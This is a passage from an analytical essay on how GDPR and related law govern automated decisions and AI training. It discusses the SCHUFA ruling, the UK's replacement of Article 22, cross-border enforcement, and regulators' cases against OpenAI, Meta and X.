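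The campaign group Big Brother Watch reported that some of HART's postcode data came from Experian, a data broker whose profiles included a category called "Asian Heritage", with generalisations about families, housing and low-paid work. The GDPR governs how Experian creates such a profile, even though the directive governs what the police do with it. Lynskey suggests that someone could challenge the profile itself as an automated decision under Article 22, or as unfair processing because it acts as a proxy for discrimination.

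Lynskey concludes that the protection is "at best, precarious", and ends by asking whether anyone should build such systems at all. Her finding is limited because she deliberately leaves aside who the controller is and how the directive's general principles apply. Those principles still bind a police force when Article 11 does not, so an inaccurate or irrelevant predictor could be unlawful even if an officer takes every decision. But they do not give a suspect the specific right to have a human reconsider the outcome.

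### Whether human involvement helps

Both rules assume that human involvement makes a decision safer. In *Automation in education*, Lynskey (2023) shows that this involvement may protect people little if the person involved does not understand the software. Century Tech, a learning platform in English schools, sorts pupils into those who deserve praise, those who need more support and those who need to make more effort. It may put a pupil in the last group for taking too long over an exercise, when the real reason is trouble concentrating or other demands on their time. Lynskey therefore wants schools to train teachers to interpret such recommendations.

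The post does not mention the GDPR, but Article 22 fits its example poorly. If a teacher considers the label before acting on it, Article 22 probably does not apply, and one label may not affect a pupil significantly enough anyway. Over several years, however, such labels could influence which class a pupil joins and what teachers expect. Article 22 may miss this gradual effect because it applies to each decision separately.

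In 2017 the editors of International Data Privacy Law raised a different objection, that bias, conscious or unconscious, and "even metabolism" influence human decisions, and that well-meaning people have prejudices they do not know about. Cate and colleagues repeated the passage in 2018 and added that human decisions are sometimes "unexplainable or irrational". They thought an algorithm might one day show that a decision was lawful and fair more convincingly than a human review could, but they considered people essential for evaluating an AI system's results and correcting wrong or unfair decisions.

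HART should therefore be compared with a custody officer who has no tool and who may also be biased. Researchers could measure how often HART was wrong, which is much harder to do for one officer's judgement. But a fault in a model affects everyone it scores, not just the people who come before one prejudiced officer. The right to human intervention can still be useful, but the reviewer needs to understand the score and have time to look at the case. According to the directive's recitals, the reviewer must also have the authority and ability to change the decision.

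### When a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice (CJEU) answered part of Lynskey's criticism in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a credit-scoring case usually known as SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the results to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions and it made none.

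The Court rejected this argument. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The Court wanted to close a gap. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to the applicant, and the lender could not do so because it generally does not know the method. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is in principle a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

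The judgment supports Lynskey's suggestion, made four years earlier, that a broker's profile could itself be an automated decision. Experian's postcode data might still not have qualified, because they were only a small part of what HART used. HART's overall score is more likely to qualify. If custody officers nearly always followed it, the police could no longer easily describe it as mere advice.

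Applying SCHUFA to HART faces two obstacles. The Court was interpreting the GDPR, not the Law Enforcement Directive, although the two rules use similar words. It was also worried about a score that passes from one organisation to another, whereas Durham Constabulary both helped to create HART and used it. A court could still apply the same reasoning, because a suspect is no better protected when the score and the decision come from the same police force.

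According to a 2023 legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, the SCHUFA ruling depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score. This makes the rule difficult to use, because applicants cannot see how often a bank departs from the score, and SCHUFA's duties depend on how its customers behave. A bank that rejects half of its low-scoring applicants after a proper review may fall outside the ruling, while the same score leads to an automated decision at another bank.

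The Court also limited the exception for decisions authorised by law. Such a law must require sound statistical methods, measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and a way for people to obtain human intervention and challenge the result. It cannot authorise profiling that breaches the GDPR's general principles or lacks a lawful basis. This makes the exception harder to abuse than Lynskey feared, at least outside policing. Much of the Court's list comes from a GDPR recital, so it is less certain that a law authorising police scores would have to meet the same standard.

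### The right to an explanation

People can hardly contest a decision if they do not know how it was made. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, and a second court then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

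According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that automatically assesses a customer's credit must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example whether she would have passed with a higher income or a longer time at the same address.

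If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. SCHUFA can therefore no longer decide for itself what to keep secret.

The judgment also gives some support to the editors' hope that software might be easier to check than people. A company can rerun its model with a different income and report what changes, while a loan officer can only guess how they would have decided. But many different changes might reverse a complex model's result, and the company has some choice over which to mention. The judgment also has little effect on the police, because it rests on a GDPR right of access and the directive contains no equally explicit right to information about automated decisions.

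### The UK's replacement

The UK kept the GDPR after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This requirement addresses Lynskey's question about the custody officer more directly than the EU text does, though it sets no threshold.

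The larger change is that the UK now generally permits solely automated decisions. Article 22B still prohibits significant decisions of this kind based on special category data, with exceptions. For most other data, a company can rely on any ordinary lawful basis, including legitimate interests, but not on the separate UK basis of "recognised legitimate interests". Article 22C requires the company to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect, and add to the safeguards.

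A British employer can therefore use software to reject applicants without asking for their consent or showing that this is necessary for a contract. Applicants have safeguards, but they usually have to invoke them themselves after being rejected. Lynskey made a similar complaint about the Court's treatment of search engines, which turned a prohibition into a right that people have to request. Supporters of the UK approach can argue that the safeguards matter more than the list of exceptions, and that few applicants refuse consent anyway. UK courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it.

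### The proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission's GDPR omnibus proposal would have replaced the "right not to be subject to" a decision with a list of the circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed, a less far-reaching change than the UK's. It would have changed little in practice, because the Court of Justice had already confirmed in SCHUFA that Article 22 is a prohibition with exceptions.

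The proposed change to the contract exception mattered more. It would have allowed an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The employer with twelve applicants could then have defended its use of software more easily, although it would still have had to offer human intervention afterwards. The change would have removed companies' uncertainty about when automation is necessary, but it would also have weakened one of the few parts of Article 22 that protect people before a decision is made.

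The member states appear to have dropped the change. Their first compromise text left it out, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), which welcomed the deletion. White's account of the position they agreed in October mentions changes on sensitive data, AI training and pseudonymisation but none to Article 22. This is consistent with the change still being left out but does not confirm it. The European Parliament could still try to bring it back.

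## Enforcement of the GDPR and its record on AI

The brother in the forum post and the rejected job applicant can each sue the company to enforce their rights, but complaining to a data protection authority is free. If the company operates in several EU countries, the authorities handle the complaint through the one-stop-shop procedure, in which one of them takes the lead.

### How a cross-border complaint proceeds

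Suppose the brother lives in Lisbon and finds that a chatbot can repeat details of his illness. He may complain to the authority where he lives, where he works or where the infringement took place, and he chooses the Portuguese one. It passes the complaint to the Irish authority, which takes the lead because the company behind the chatbot has its main EU establishment in Dublin. The Portuguese authority stays involved as a "concerned" authority, as does the authority of any other member state whose residents the processing is likely to affect substantially.

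The Irish authority investigates under Irish procedural rules. It must share relevant information with the concerned authorities, try to reach consensus and send them a draft decision. They then have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned" objection, which must show that the draft poses a significant risk to people's rights or to the free flow of data.

If the Irish authority rejects an objection, the EDPB settles the dispute by a two-thirds majority. The Irish authority must then base its final decision on the EDPB's. If the complaint fails, the Portuguese authority adopts the rejection, so that the brother can challenge it in a Portuguese court.

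Under the 1995 directive, several authorities could investigate the same company and reach different results. The GDPR's one-stop-shop gives companies a single regulator and was meant to give people the same protection everywhere. It does not cover companies with no establishment in the EU, so any national authority can act against them within its own country, which proved important for ChatGPT.

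### Why complaints stall

Gentile and Lynskey (2022) argue in *Deficient by Design?* that lenient authorities are a result of a flawed enforcement system as well as a cause of its failures. Critics usually blame delays on particular authorities, above all the Irish one, which is the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies. More money would help an overworked authority, but it would not change who decides what to investigate.

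They use an Irish investigation of Twitter to show how much the lead authority controls. Ireland limited its inquiry to whether Twitter had properly reported and documented a data breach. Other authorities objected that Twitter had also broken the rules on security and accountability, but the inquiry had not examined these points, so the EDPB lacked the material to decide them. The German side proposed a fine of between €7.3 million and €22 million, but Ireland fined Twitter €450,000.

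National procedures also hinder enforcement. The GDPR lets people ask a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf, but the Irish authority reportedly demanded more information about such complaints after the Norwegian and Czech authorities had accepted them. Authorities also disagree about settlements. If the lead authority settles a complaint informally, it may never write a draft decision for the other authorities to object to.

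The GDPR does not guarantee the brother a right to take part in the Irish proceedings or to answer the company's evidence. If the Irish regulator upholds his complaint but orders only a weak remedy, he may have to go to court in Dublin to challenge it. A large company can afford litigation in several countries much more easily than he can.

Gentile and Lynskey nevertheless give a mixed answer to the question in their title. They think authorities could correct many of the faults under the existing rules by cooperating sincerely, and that the EDPB could be firmer with lead authorities. If that failed, the European Commission could take member states to court, with new legislation as a last resort. This weakens the argument that the design is to blame, but a procedure that can work is still fragile if it depends so heavily on one authority's goodwill.

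Later cases suggest they were right about the EDPB. Its intervention had already led Ireland to quadruple a fine on WhatsApp in 2021. In May 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion over data transfers to the United States, after the EDPB overruled its plan to impose no fine. In January 2025 the EU's General Court confirmed that the EDPB can order a lead authority to widen an investigation. But the EDPB intervenes only after the lead authority has produced a draft, which can take years.

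Brito Bastos and Pałka (2023), in *Is Centralised General Data Protection Regulation Enforcement a Constitutional Necessity?*, propose centralising cases of "common European concern" and leaving ordinary cross-border cases with national authorities. An AI model trained on posts from every member state seems an obvious candidate for central enforcement. Gentile and Lynskey are more cautious about centralisation, because governments may refuse to give up power and industry may find it easier to capture one body than many. People would also lose the advantage of a nearby authority.

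### What happens to people who complain

Lynskey also co-wrote, with 12 others, *The right to lodge a data protection complaint* (González Fuster, Ausloos and colleagues, 2022), a study commissioned by the digital rights group Access Now. In April 2022, they examined the websites of authorities in 12 member states. They usually found the complaint form within two to five clicks, but had much more trouble when they tried to complain from another country.

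The GDPR lets people choose where to complain, but online complaint forms in three countries took away much of that choice. The Dutch form rejected foreign postcodes. Poland's portal worked only in Polish and was hard to use without a Polish identity number or bank account. A researcher who tried to reach the Spanish form from Belgium passed the identity check but then got an error message.

Some forms also limited what people could complain about. On the Irish form, people had to choose from a list of problems, such as a refusal to delete data, with no option for anything else. A complaint that a company had breached a general principle did not seem to fit any of the listed problems. Someone might therefore have struggled to complain that AI training breached purpose limitation, though the study did not test this example.

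Most authorities failed to tell people that they could go to court if they heard nothing for three months. Few explained that an authority in another country might take over. In one case, a man complained to the Romanian authority in May 2018 that he kept receiving a newsletter after unsubscribing. The Hungarian authority took the lead and in December gave him eight days to supply evidence and personal details, including his mother's name. It closed the case in June 2020 without investigating the merits.

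The study is better evidence that people face obstacles when they complain than of how often those obstacles stop them. The researchers looked at websites and a selection of published decisions, and did not follow a sample of complaints from start to finish. Official statistics could not show how often complaints failed either, because authorities counted withdrawn, settled and inadmissible complaints in different ways, and Spain's authority reported that it had resolved 101% of its complaints in 2021.

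### The 2025 regulation on procedure

The EU has since adopted Regulation 2025/2518, which sets common rules for cross-border cases. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 but will apply only to complaints lodged and investigations opened after 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation*. Purely domestic complaints will stay under national rules.

The brother will have to provide only a few pieces of information, including his contact details, something that identifies the company and a description of the infringement. If the Portuguese authority finds his complaint admissible, the Irish authority will have to accept that finding. The Portuguese authority must normally pass the complaint on within six weeks. After confirming that it is competent, the Irish authority has 15 months to produce a draft decision, or up to 27 in exceptionally complex cases.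 A simpler procedure, for cases that raise no new difficulty, has a limit of 12 months.

The regulation also improves the complainant's position during the investigation. Before the Irish authority dismisses the complaint, it must give him three to six weeks to respond to its reasons, and he can ask to see the file if the decision is likely to harm his interests. In complex cases, the other authorities can comment on a summary of the key issues before the Irish authority drafts its decision. That might have exposed the disagreement in the Twitter case earlier, but it does not let them control the scope of the inquiry.

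The deadlines may prove weak, since a late decision remains valid. The regulation also lets an authority close a complaint about an individual's rights early if the company shows that it has ended the alleged infringement. The complainant has four weeks to object. If the chatbot company blocked every output about the brother, it might persuade the authority to close his case before anyone decided whether the training was lawful. The lead authority could still investigate that question but would not be required to.

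### Resources and fines

Many authorities have been unable to keep up with the increase in complaints. Lynskey reported in 2023 that 82% of the authorities that answered an EDPB questionnaire said they lacked resources. Ireland received 910 complaints in 2013 and about three times as many between May and December 2018.

Lynskey cites figures from the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. In 2021–22 it handled 40,000 complaints and issued four GDPR fines, worth £663,000 in total, but no other penalties or enforcement notices under the law. It later decided not to fine two police forces that had secretly recorded more than 200,000 phone calls, some with victims of crime.

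Fines have since become much larger. The UK regulator fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million in October 2025 after a cyberattack, about 21 times the 2021–22 total. Ireland fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025 over transfers of data to China. These cases show that regulators can punish large companies, but they are little evidence of how regulators treat an ordinary complaint.

Lynskey calls the number of fines a crude measure, since few fines could mean either weak enforcement or good compliance. Other evidence pointed to weak enforcement. In 2022, the legal scholar Filippo Lancieri reviewed 26 empirical studies of European and Californian privacy law and concluded that non-compliance was widespread. One finding was that 85% of Europe's most visited websites continued to track users who had opted out.

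### The case for and against informal enforcement

Authorities that cannot investigate everything have to choose which cases to pursue, and many prefer persuasion to penalties. The theory behind this preference comes from the regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who proposed that a regulator should start with persuasion, then move to warnings and finally penalties if the company does not respond. The GDPR gives authorities some discretion, because it requires them to investigate complaints only "to the extent appropriate".

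Lynskey doubts that the GDPR leaves regulators as much room to rely on persuasion as they assume. The GDPR mentions amicable settlement once, in a recital about local disputes, and its provisions on fines do not suggest that persuasion must come first. A complaint that ends without a binding decision may leave the complainant with nothing to challenge in court. If the authority does not publish its criteria, nobody can check whether it treats similar companies alike. She considers persuasion particularly unsuitable where the harm may be irreversible or the company is reluctant to comply.

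She claims only that there is too little evidence to tell whether informal enforcement works. The best argument for it in AI is that an authority can ask a developer to filter data before training, when doing so is much easier than removing data from a trained model.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission makes this argument in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. Companies voluntarily discuss planned products with its staff, who try to identify serious risks and change the design before any processing begins. The authority calls this a "quasi-regulatory sandbox" and keeps it separate from formal inquiries. Its AI work increased significantly over the five years, partly because of generative AI. The issues included transparency, lawful basis, data minimisation, children's data and the right to object.

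This approach can protect millions of people who would never have complained. But the account comes from the authority itself, and outsiders cannot easily compare what it asked for with what companies were already planning. A company may also treat a lack of objection as approval. A published decision, which other companies could follow and complainants could contest, would reduce both problems.

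### Italy's case against OpenAI

The first major confrontation over generative AI began on 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. The Italian authority (the Garante) ordered OpenAI to suspend access to ChatGPT in Italy during an investigation, as described in Context's *Will Italy's decision on ChatGPT stand the test of time?*. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so the Garante did not need to wait for a lead authority.

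OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after giving people more information about how it used their data and a way to object to training, and adding an age check. The order therefore led to quick changes, but it did not settle whether the original training was lawful.

The Garante did not decide its case against OpenAI until November 2024, when it fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign (Chiara, 2025). It found that OpenAI had lacked a lawful basis for training and had also broken the rules on transparency, accuracy, children's data and the reporting of data breaches.

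The decision, the best-known European ruling against the training of a generative model, no longer stands. An Italian court suspended it on 21 March 2025 and later overturned its substance, according to a commentary from the Cross-Border Data Forum. In 2025 the Garante also fined Luka, the American developer of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, so the commentary overstates when it describes the overturned fine as Europe's only final GDPR enforcement action concerning the period when generative AI reached the public.

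OpenAI had meanwhile established itself in Ireland, and the Irish data protection authority became its lead authority. Italy can now take provisional measures against OpenAI only in urgent cases. It could act quickly in 2023 partly because the one-stop-shop did not yet apply to the company. According to *AI at risk in the EU*, Italy later moved to ban the model of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that also had no EU establishment, while some other authorities opened investigations.

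### Ireland's cases on Meta and X

Meta planned to start training its AI in June 2024 on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. The privacy group noyb complained in 11 countries, and the Irish authority asked Meta to wait. Meta paused the plan, and the authority asked the EDPB for the opinion on AI models that the Board issued that December.

Meta began training in May 2025, about 11 months late. By then it had agreed to give users longer notice and clearer information, make its objection form easier to use, and filter the training data. The Irish authority did not prohibit the training and said it would continue to monitor it. A German consumer group sought an injunction against Meta, but the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused it, accepting in those interim proceedings that Meta could rely on legitimate interests.

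*AI at risk in the EU* treats the delay as a failure of implementation, because the UK had "swiftly determined" under broadly the same law that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. The UK did move faster, but the paper overstates the contrast. Meta resumed training in the UK in September 2024, but the British regulator said explicitly that it had not approved it. The EU's slower process produced a published opinion that also applies to other developers.

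The Irish authority was firmer with X, which had begun using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok before people had an effective way to object. In August 2024 the authority went to the High Court in Dublin, using an emergency power for the first time. X agreed to stop using posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and the case ended in September when X made that commitment permanent. Because X settled, the court did not rule on whether the training was lawful. The authority opened a formal inquiry into that question in April 2025.

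### Whether the GDPR was a brake on generative AI

Lynskey wrote in 2023 that data protection law had recently acted as "a first brake on the deployment of generative AI". Her description was accurate. Italy intervened more than a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, and authorities later delayed AI training at Meta and restricted it at X. In each case the company kept its product and changed how it handled data, so the law affected the timing and conditions of AI training more than whether it happened.

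The cases also support her doubts about informal enforcement. Regulators obtained the quickest changes through temporary orders, negotiation and undertakings, none of which produced a lasting ruling on the central legal question. Other developers therefore cannot rely on X's undertaking to learn what the law requires.

Gentile's *The (In)Effectiveness of EU Data Protection* offers a more favourable way to judge this record. She replies to several critics, including her former co-author, and argues that attacks on data protection often resemble a wider campaign against human rights. She considers the right to data protection valuable, even if enforcement is imperfect, because it lets people and institutions repeatedly challenge those who hold power over data. Meta's long exchange with noyb, the Irish authority and the EDPB fits that description well, though applying it to Meta is an inference.

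Her reply is stronger against those who want to weaken the right than against Lynskey, who wants it to work better. Repeated scrutiny improved Meta's objection form, but it did not give Europeans a say before Meta drew up its plans. Such scrutiny also favours people supported by an organisation like noyb.
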